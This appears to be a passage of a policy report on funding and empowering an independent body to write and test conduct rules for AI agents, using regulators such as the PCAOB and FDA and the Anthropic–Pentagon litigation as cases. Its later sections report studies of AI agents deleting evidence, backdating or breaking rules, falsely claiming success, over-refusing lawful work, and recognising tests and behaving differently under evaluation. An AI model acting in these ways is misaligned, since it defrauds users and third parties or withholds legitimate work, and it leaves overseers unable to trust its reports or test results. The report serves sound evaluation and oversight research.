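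| Pressure on the PCAOB | Where it came from | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, 2006–2010 | An inspected audit firm and an advocacy group | Members' protection from removal |
| Leaked plans, 2015–2017 | An inspected audit firm | The secrecy of inspections |
| House bill, 2025 | Legislators | The board's existence |
| Budgets and appointments, 2025–2026 | The SEC | Pay, staff numbers and priorities |

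None of these four came directly from the companies that pay the fee. The companies may still have had an influence, because Atkins's arguments about costs are the ones a payer would make, and businesses can lobby the SEC and Congress. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the new board is loosening rules because audit firms dislike them or because the administration favors deregulation in general. Either way, a levy on AI developers could raise the money reliably and still leave the standards body dependent on whichever officials approve its budget.

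### Britain's advertising levy

British advertisers fund their own regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which rules on complaints about misleading or offensive ads. They normally pay a levy of 0.1% on the advertising space they buy, which adds £1,000 to a £1 million purchase. The money usually goes through the advertising agency to the Advertising Standards Board of Finance, or to a sister body for broadcast advertising. These bodies fund the ASA without telling it which advertisers have paid or how much.

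The industry introduced the levy in the 1970s, after the government threatened to regulate advertising by law. Paying it is voluntary, but advertisers have to follow the ASA's rulings whether they pay or not. The ASA has ruled against large advertisers, including HSBC in 2022 and Shell in 2023, both over misleading environmental claims, which suggests that an advertiser's size doesn't deter it. Nobody has compared the ASA with a similar regulator that knows who its payers are, so it is unclear how much the secrecy contributes to its independence.

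The advertising industry can still influence the ASA in two other ways. Its trade bodies run the boards that collect the money, so they could agree to restrict the ASA's budget. A committee of industry bodies also writes the advertising code for non-broadcast media, although most members of the council that judges complaints come from outside the industry. An AI body funded entirely by three developers could hardly hide who its payers were, but a separate collector could at least keep the people who grade the invoice tests from knowing which developers had paid late or objected to the bill.

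### Britain's gambling levy

Britain used to require gambling companies, as a condition of their licenses, to contribute toward research, prevention and treatment of gambling addiction, but it set no minimum, and some gave as little as £1 a year. Much of the money went to a charity, GambleAware, which commissioned treatment and research. In 2022 the National Health Service in England stopped taking the charity's money for its gambling clinics, partly because some patients were uncomfortable with a service that the industry helped fund.

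A statutory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Companies now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, and online casinos and betting sites pay the highest rate. The Gambling Commission collects the levy, which the government expected to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, through public bodies such as the health service and the national research funder.

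The change ended the companies' power to withhold money from researchers they disliked. It is too recent to show whether the research has become more critical of the industry. The government has its own conflict of interest, since it collects more than £3 billion a year in gambling taxes and now oversees how the levy is spent. Because the levy is a percentage, it will raise less money if prevention works and people gamble less.

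### American drug user fees

Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, and companies also pay yearly fees for drugs already on the market. These fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on reviewing human drugs. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the FDA doesn't lose that fee by rejecting it.

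The terms expire every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with the industry over the fees and what the agency will do with them, and Congress then votes on the law. The FDA typically commits to deciding on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within six. Since 2007, the law has also required the agency to consult patient and consumer groups and to publish minutes of its meetings with the industry.

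FDA drug reviews took more than three years in 1983 and less than one in 2017, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020). The share of new drugs with at least two main clinical trials behind them fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017. User fees may have contributed to this fall, but in 1997 Congress also explicitly allowed approval based on a single trial, and more of the recent drugs treat cancer or rare diseases, where large trials are difficult.

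The review deadlines provide the best evidence that the negotiated terms affected decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Few drugs were withdrawn in either group, so this estimate is very uncertain, and FDA staff disputed some of the data.

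The harm from rushed drug approvals also has to be weighed against the benefit of faster access. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs the FDA later withdrew. So the fees may have been good for patients overall even if the review deadlines caused some bad approvals.

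Payers can therefore influence a regulator without paying for any particular decision. If developers funded an AI testing body in return for a promise to test every new agent within 30 days, a tester on day 29 with 100 ambiguous invoice cases still to grade might pass them without proper review. Keeping the funding independent of the verdicts would not reduce this pressure to rush. The testing body would need to be free to miss the deadline, or the law would need to treat an unfinished test as a failure.

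### When the government is the customer

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for keeping limits on the government's use of its models. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That fall the department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

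According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on 24 February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by the evening of 27 February, the Department would either declare it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply the models without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

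The formal designation followed in early March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never before given an American company such a designation. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two statutes.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The Department argued that it couldn't trust a vendor whose limits might interfere with an operation. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, makes the Department's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepting that a company may criticize the government and decline its business,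 but objecting to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The Department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the same two limits were in force, and had kept negotiating with it after calling it a risk. By then the Department had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. Lin agreed that the Department could choose any supplier, but did not agree that it could impose such broad penalties. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

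A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under the other statute, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found ample support for the Department's decision to exclude Claude. It reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from carrying out government users' requests. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure that Claude would work when needed. In the majority's view, the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

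The courts also described the refusals differently. According to Lin's order, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it heard about it. The two limits in the military contract were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But Anthropic also trains its models on general principles, so the Department could reasonably expect an occasional refusal that no contract term had specified.

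The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about what "supply chain risk" means. The statute covers people who sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in the case. The majority held that no bad motive was necessary, so limits built in openly could qualify. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive, intentionally subversive acts. CCIA argues that the majority's reading allows an openly stated license term to count as a security threat.

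On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

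### A standard funded by the same government

Suppose a levy-funded federal body wrote the rule on backdating. On 8 October, a government purchasing officer tells an agent to date an order 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year, so that it draws on money that would otherwise have expired. The officer says the supplier agreed by phone in September. A sensible rule might have the agent ask for some record of that call before going ahead, but the officer's agency might prefer an agent that takes the officer's word for it.

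A clause that allows all lawful uses wouldn't cover plain falsification. But someone has to decide what is lawful when the facts are unclear, and the Department wanted to make that decision itself. The appeals court's reasoning would let an agency exclude an AI agent for its built-in hesitation, at least where national security is involved. The ruling doesn't stop a developer from selling a cautious agent to everyone else.

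An advantage of a common standard is that an agency couldn't get a more compliant agent by changing suppliers. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic partly because other vendors hadn't raised the same objections. If the law required every developer's agent to ask for a record of the phone call, an agency would have to seek an exemption or get the rule changed to avoid this.

The levy protects the people who write the rule when private customers object, but it wouldn't protect them from a government that objected, which could cut their budget, as the SEC did to the PCAOB, or replace them. Nobody has shown that a government did this to an AI standards body over a refusal rule, and no such body exists yet. But the White House has asked developers to withhold models from Britain's institute, and officials reportedly told the American center to stop publishing on leading models.

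Giving the body too much protection also raises a fair democratic objection. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but not a panel of experts that wrongly forbids a lawful military operation. Congress could reasonably set the rules for military agents itself and leave the standards body with ordinary commercial and administrative uses, including the officer's purchase order.

### Safeguards and how they have held up

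| Safeguard | Where it has operated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory payment | PCAOB, British gambling | Payers can't withhold money, but the gambling levy is very new |
| Separate, confidential collection | British advertising | The regulator rules against big advertisers, though nobody has isolated the effect |
| Funding for several years | FDA | Stable income, but payers help set the terms at each renewal |
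| Fixed terms for board members | PCAOB | Weak since 2010, because the SEC can remove members at will |
| Published findings | PCAOB | Reports appear regularly, with some criticisms left out |

Fixing the PCAOB's budget at its 2025 level for five years would have softened the recent cuts, giving it $37.6 million more in 2026 and, assuming the SEC approves the latest budget, $49.7 million more in 2027. But it would also have locked in the growth that Christina Ho considered wasteful. An AI body could reduce that problem by returning unspent money to the payers. The law could also avoid the FDA's periodic bargaining by continuing the old budget, adjusted for inflation, whenever Congress fails to agree on a new one.

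Guaranteed funding is of limited use if the head of an agency declines it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, draws its funds from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't depend on yearly votes in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director declined the next installment, and that July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

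Appointments therefore matter as much as the budget. The 2010 ruling makes it risky for a body that enforces federal law to rely on protecting its members from removal. A private body that only wrote standards, like FASB, might have more freedom, although a government agency would then have to decide whether to adopt its rules. Congress could also spread nominations among several institutions, so that no single official could replace the whole board at once. The PCAOB offers no evidence on whether this would work, because the SEC appoints all five members.

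A legal duty to publish findings also needs a deadline. The PCAOB publishes its inspection reports, but by law it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. That gives firms a reason to improve, but a similar delay for AI agents could leave customers relying on an agent with known faults for up to a year.

For government buyers, the law could require any exemption from a conduct standard to be in writing, name the official responsible, and set an expiry date. The agency would publish the exemption, or show it to a congressional committee if it were secret. No body discussed here has tried this with AI agents. The requirement wouldn't stop a determined administration, but an agency that wanted agents to accept undocumented September phone calls would have to record that request under an official's name.

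## Could an independently funded body write and test conduct rules that change what is sold?

A standards body could have a secure budget and an honest board and still not change the agents that businesses buy. A levy pays the people who write and test the rules, but developers still earn their income from customers. A developer could ignore the new standard and keep selling a less strict agent, unless somebody else made the stricter one worth selling.

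### From a written rule to a product

A law could do this most directly, by barring developers from selling a bookkeeping agent that fails the body's test. A developer that pleased the few customers who want false dates would then risk its whole bookkeeping business. None of the state laws described above does this. Kalkar and colleagues also list a Virginia law that directs a state commission to study whether IVOs are workable, and an Ohio bill for a voluntary IVO license. They would have lawmakers decide for each use whether to require an independent check, since the same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs one. By that reasoning, lawmakers might require a check for an agent that keeps the manufacturer's books but not for one that writes its brochures.

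Without a legal duty, the body could publish scores and hope that buyers use them. Dave and colleagues describe how scores reach customers through leaderboards and news coverage, and how investors and regulators use them too. In the invoice case, however, a manufacturer that wants false dates could use the leaderboard to find a low-scoring agent. The scores would be more useful to its outside auditor or its bank, either of which might ask why it picked that agent.

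A published score also gives developers a target to optimize for. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers over 40 monthly rounds. Keeping the test questions private narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They treat this as a hypothesis because they set many of the assumptions by hand.

Large buyers could write the standard into their contracts. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that contracts often require compliance with a standard when no law does, and that regulators often adopt such standards later. Suppose a carmaker buys parts from the manufacturer and requires its suppliers to use agents that pass the backdating test. The manufacturer would then risk losing a major contract if it chose a lax agent. A government could require the same of its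 contractors, although it might exempt its own agents.

Insurance probably wouldn't cover the false date itself, but an insurer might cover accidental losses, such as a payment made because of a forged supplier email, only if the manufacturer used a certified agent. If the certificate covered both forged emails and backdating, an agent bought to qualify for the insurance would also have to follow the rule on backdating.

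Courts could also use the standard to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, even if the industry hasn't adopted it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which few tug owners then supplied. Someone who lost money by relying on the manufacturer's accounts could similarly argue that the developer shouldn't have sold an agent that had failed a public test. This would be slow, though, and the manager who ordered the false date is a more obvious person to sue.

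Only the legal duty works when both the customer and the developer would rather ignore the rule. The other routes need a third party, such as the carmaker or the bank, that stands to lose from a false date and can put pressure on the customer or the developer.

### Who decides what the rule requires

Who writes a rule matters more when the rule has more force. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that developers now train their models on company-written policies with too little public input. They propose existing law as a source of rules, because legislatures and courts have a legitimacy that companies lack. An agent would have to obey the rules that would bind a person doing the same work. They call this a lower bound that other standards can add to.

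The body would need little authority of its own to write that an agent must not enter a false date on an invoice to move taxable profit, since that is plainly fraud. But Kolt and colleagues list several choices that somebody has to make, including whose law applies, which areas of law count and how certain compliance must be. If the manufacturer is in Ohio, its subsidiary is in Germany and the agent runs on a server in Ireland, the body has to choose which country's law to use. Legal concepts such as intent are also hard to apply to AI systems, so the body might need to replace "meant to deceive" with something a tester can observe, such as a delivery note in the file that contradicts the date.

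Existing law won't settle how suspicious an agent should be, whether one question to the manager is enough, or whether the agent should leave a note for the auditors. These are contested judgments, and testers already make them. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 current models in simulated business software. After seeing a first version of the results, they ruled on some unclear cases, including when a model's premature report of success counts as a false claim. Those rulings look reasonable, but they alone reclassified 33 runs by nine models as violations and raised the violation rate of Claude Opus 5.5 from 17% to 22%.

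A sensible body would treat the two kinds of rule differently. It could set a pass mark for avoiding conduct that the law already forbids, and report what each agent does in contested cases without grading it. Customers could then choose between an agent that asks questions and one that leaves notes, and a legislature could require one of those behaviours.

### The proposal for an audit standards board

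Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board to write standards for AI audits and keep revising them. They think fixed standards fail for several reasons:

- Developers change their products quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved through new underlying models and gained the ability to handle images.
- Larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted, so the standard has no test for them.
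- People build new things around a model. Nobody auditing early text models tested for multi-step projects, and then AutoGPT, a 2023 program, chained model calls together to attempt them.
- Other technology changes too. A programming model that poses little biological risk today may pose more once biological design tools improve.
- Test questions leak into training data, or developers learn them in some other way.

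They also warn that a numerical limit can become a target, which is another reason to expect developers to tune their agents to pass narrowly.

The board would work more like FASB, which issues guidance when new accounting questions come up, or OSHA, which writes letters explaining how its workplace safety rules apply to new cases. It would combine lasting principles with detailed rules that it could change quickly. Some audits would cover the AI system, others the developer's management, and others a particular use such as medicine. Developers, auditors, regulators and people harmed by AI would take part continuously, because a single consultation would soon be out of date.

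Suppose the board has a rule that an agent must not help falsify a record. A year later, purchasing agents start handing tasks to other companies' agents, and one of those other agents enters the false date. An auditor could ask the board whether the first agent broke the rule and get an answer in weeks. Under a fixed standard, the auditor would have to guess or wait for the next edition.

Manheim and colleagues are less clear about how much power the board should have. In one place they write that audits should establish facts and leave requirements to regulators and lawmakers. In another they want standards groups to define tests that a model must pass before its developer can continue work on it or release it. In the invoice example, the first approach would lead to a published score and the second to a ban. Manheim and colleagues also want the industry's active support, though they warn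 that industries often capture their standards. They leave the board's funding to a coalition that includes the developers. A levy would solve this funding problem, as long as those paying it had no say over individual rules.

### A test that counts both mistakes

An agent can fail the manufacturer by falsifying an invoice or by refusing to do ordinary bookkeeping. A test that counts only falsified invoices rewards an agent for doing nothing. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) likewise points out that agents that take no action get perfect safety scores.

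Suppose, using invented numbers, that the body stages 500 fraudulent requests and 500 lawful ones. The one-sided test requires an agent to carry out no more than 5% of the fraudulent requests. The two-sided test also requires it to refuse no more than 10% of the lawful ones.

| Agent | Fraudulent requests carried out | Lawful requests refused | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
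| Refuses everything | 0 (0%) | 500 (100%) | Pass | Fail |
| Does whatever it is told | 500 (100%) | 0 (0%) | Fail | Fail |
| Overcautious | 5 (1%) | 110 (22%) | Pass | Fail |
| Discerning | 20 (4%) | 40 (8%) | Pass | Pass |

The one-sided test would rank the useless agent first. Something close to this happened in tests by Sadon and colleagues. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates, 23%, but completed its task correctly in only 30 of 122 answered runs, the fewest of any model. GPT-6 Astra had a similar violation rate and completed its task correctly in 88 of 123.

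The lawful requests have to resemble the fraudulent ones, or an agent could pass by spotting suspicious words. *AgentBoundary* (2026) requires both versions of a test to use the same task, tools and records, and to differ only in the facts that decide whether the action is allowed. In both versions of an invoice test, for example, the manager might write, "Get this cost into last year." If the delivery note shows that the goods arrived on 28 December, the agent should record an accrual, but if they arrived on 5 January, it should decline.

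In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 2,500 long interactions with agents into safe completions, correct refusals, unsafe completions, over-refusals and cases that a technical failure left unresolved. In their preliminary results for 13 models, Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe-completion rate of 4% and an over-refusal rate of 17%. Llama-3.3-70B had rates of 7% and 10%. Mistral Large 3 had rates of 58% and 33%, so a model that refuses more lawful requests isn't necessarily safer.

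Their combined score matches the geometric mean of the percentage of unsafe requests a model avoids completing and the percentage of legitimate tasks it completes. This is a good choice because a model that refused everything would score zero, rather than the 50 it would get with an ordinary average.

### What recent tests have found

Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes early experiments, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which people instructed an agent to report die rolls or taxable income for them. GPT-4 followed fully dishonest instructions 93% of the time in the die game, compared with 42% for human agents. In the tax game, the figures were 61% and 26%. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the particular task was the most effective safeguard, and general appeals to ethics did less. This favors a specific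 rule, such as one on invoice dates, over a general principle of honesty.

Some newer models do much better on flagrant crimes. In January 2026, *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models that were told they were monitoring a company's messages, should obey its chief executive and should protect its profits. The chief executive then asked them to delete messages from an employee who had found fraud and was lying injured in the basement. Models deleted the evidence in 105 of 160 runs. Seven models did so every time and four never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help in all ten of its runs. The test used a single scenario and a prompt that pushed hard toward obedience, so its results are weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave in an ordinary office.

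Rivasseau classed refusing without calling for help as merely neutral. That seems right when someone is bleeding, but few businesses would want a purchasing agent to call the tax office about a date.

The closest study to the invoice case, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), tested 12 models as simulated purchasing agents. Each model received a regulation on larger purchases and a list of vendors, and the environmentally certified vendors cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. When the rule said that larger purchases required a certified vendor and the prompt mentioned no penalty, most models complied every time. When the prompt added that the fine was small and an audit unlikely, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. It seemed to treat the fine as part of the cost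 of the purchase. A manager's permission to bypass the rule also caused many violations.

Ten of the 12 were open-weight models, so the strongest commercial agents may do better. Neither standard benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply, so there is good reason to test conduct directly. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking. If the manufacturer kept the logs, an auditor could find most of these violations by reading them.

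Sadon and colleagues' results from October 2026 cover stronger models. Of 2,304 answered runs, 40% contained a violation, and even the four best models had violations in 22% to 24% of theirs. Only 13 runs involved an action against a stated policy, and nearly all of those were attempts to purge records that the company had to keep. False claims were far more common, appearing in 290 runs. Often the model told a customer that it had made a change the system had refused. A conduct standard that covered only refusals would miss most of these violations. The 41 tasks aren't a random sample of office work, though, so the 40% is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave on the job.

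Agents may commit more violations on longer assignments, so tests that end when the agent first stops may understate how often agents break rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) keeps agents working after the user has left by sending a new prompt each time they stop. One group of its tasks tempts the agent to delete emails that a company must preserve for a lawsuit.

### Agents that recognize a test

A test can mislead even if the developer doesn't cheat, because many models can tell a staged task from a real one. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), frontier models distinguished records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 expressed awareness of being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment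 evaluation. A model might recognize other tests without mentioning it.

It is less certain whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes 2025 research in which strengthening or weakening models' awareness of a test changed their safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. Another group changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. A similar 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator once declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

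In the invoice test, the body could make its staged requests look more like real work, as Okamoto and colleagues did by placing theirs in an ordinary workplace chat. It could also compare the results with logs from customers who agreed to share them. If an agent backdated 4% of staged fraudulent invoices but 11% of similar ones in the logs, the certificate shouldn't rely on the 4% figure. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes a formal version of this caution, in which an auditor limits the safety claim to the conditions of the test.

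### Updates and access

A result also becomes out of date when the developer updates the agent. Kalkar and colleagues add that a finding shouldn't automatically be applied to a different workflow, customer base or country, and that checking should continue after release. Repeating the full invoice test after every update would be slow, but the body could rerun 200 of the fraudulent requests automatically. If the agent's backdating rate had risen from 4% to 12%, it would backdate in about 24 of the 200 cases instead of about eight, which would justify a full test. The shorter test would probably miss a rise from 4% to 6%.

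The body can run staged requests through an ordinary customer account, but it needs permission from the customer or the developer to read real logs. It may also need access to the model's internals to check whether an agent is behaving well only because it recognizes a test. In one experiment, researchers adjusted a model's internal activations during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. No customer account would allow this. A law that gave the body a right to test only through a customer account would therefore leave open whether an agent was behaving well only because it recognized the test.

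### What New York City's audit law achieved

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias and publish the results. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on interviews with auditors and other experts. It found published audits from only about 20 of the city's roughly 200,000 employers.

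The low count doesn't prove that nearly everyone broke the law. Many employers don't use such tools, some commissioned an audit but kept it private, and others decided that the law didn't apply to them. After lobbying by large employers and software vendors, the final rules covered only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, so an employer could argue that a person always made the final choice. The duty fell on employers, although an earlier version would have put it on the vendors that build the tools.

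Employers had little to gain from publishing audit results. A bad result could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for noncompliance was $500 to $1,500 a day. Some clients waited to see whether the city would enforce the law. The law didn't require anyone to stop using a biased tool. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. One company had no records of applicants' gender, so it assumed an even split.

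The law produced a standard test, and some auditors thought it had spread better practices among companies. So a rule-writer can produce a standard test and still change few products. A backdating law with the same weaknesses would let the manufacturer say that its agent only assisted the finance manager, and would let the developer keep selling an agent that had failed the test.

### Whether money is the main obstacle

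Experience so far partly supports the view that funding matters less than access and enforcement. New York's employers were supposed to pay for their own audits, and more money for auditors wouldn't have closed the loopholes or raised the fines. Anthropic could redact METR's evidence even though it didn't pay for METR's work, and Britain's institute lost access to American models for a time despite its large budget. On this view, a well-funded body with neither a right to test nor a penalty for failing can only publish advice, so reformers should focus their political effort on securing both.

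The best reply is that access and enforcement cost money every year. Groves wants regulators to have enough resources to hire enforcement staff, and some interviewees doubted that New York's agency could enforce the law properly. Testing ten purchasing agents after each of four major updates a year, at $200,000 a test, would cost $8 million a year, most of the American center's total funding. If the body relied on voluntary contributions or a yearly budget vote, the testing could lapse even if no one challenged the body's legal powers.

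The first obstacle depends on the test. A large budget is little use for testing a safeguard inside a developer's own systems until the tester has a right of access. The invoice test can start with an ordinary account, so a body with secure funding could publish a credible score before any legislature acts. Getting a developer to withdraw an agent that fails would still take a law, or enough buyers who refuse to use it.
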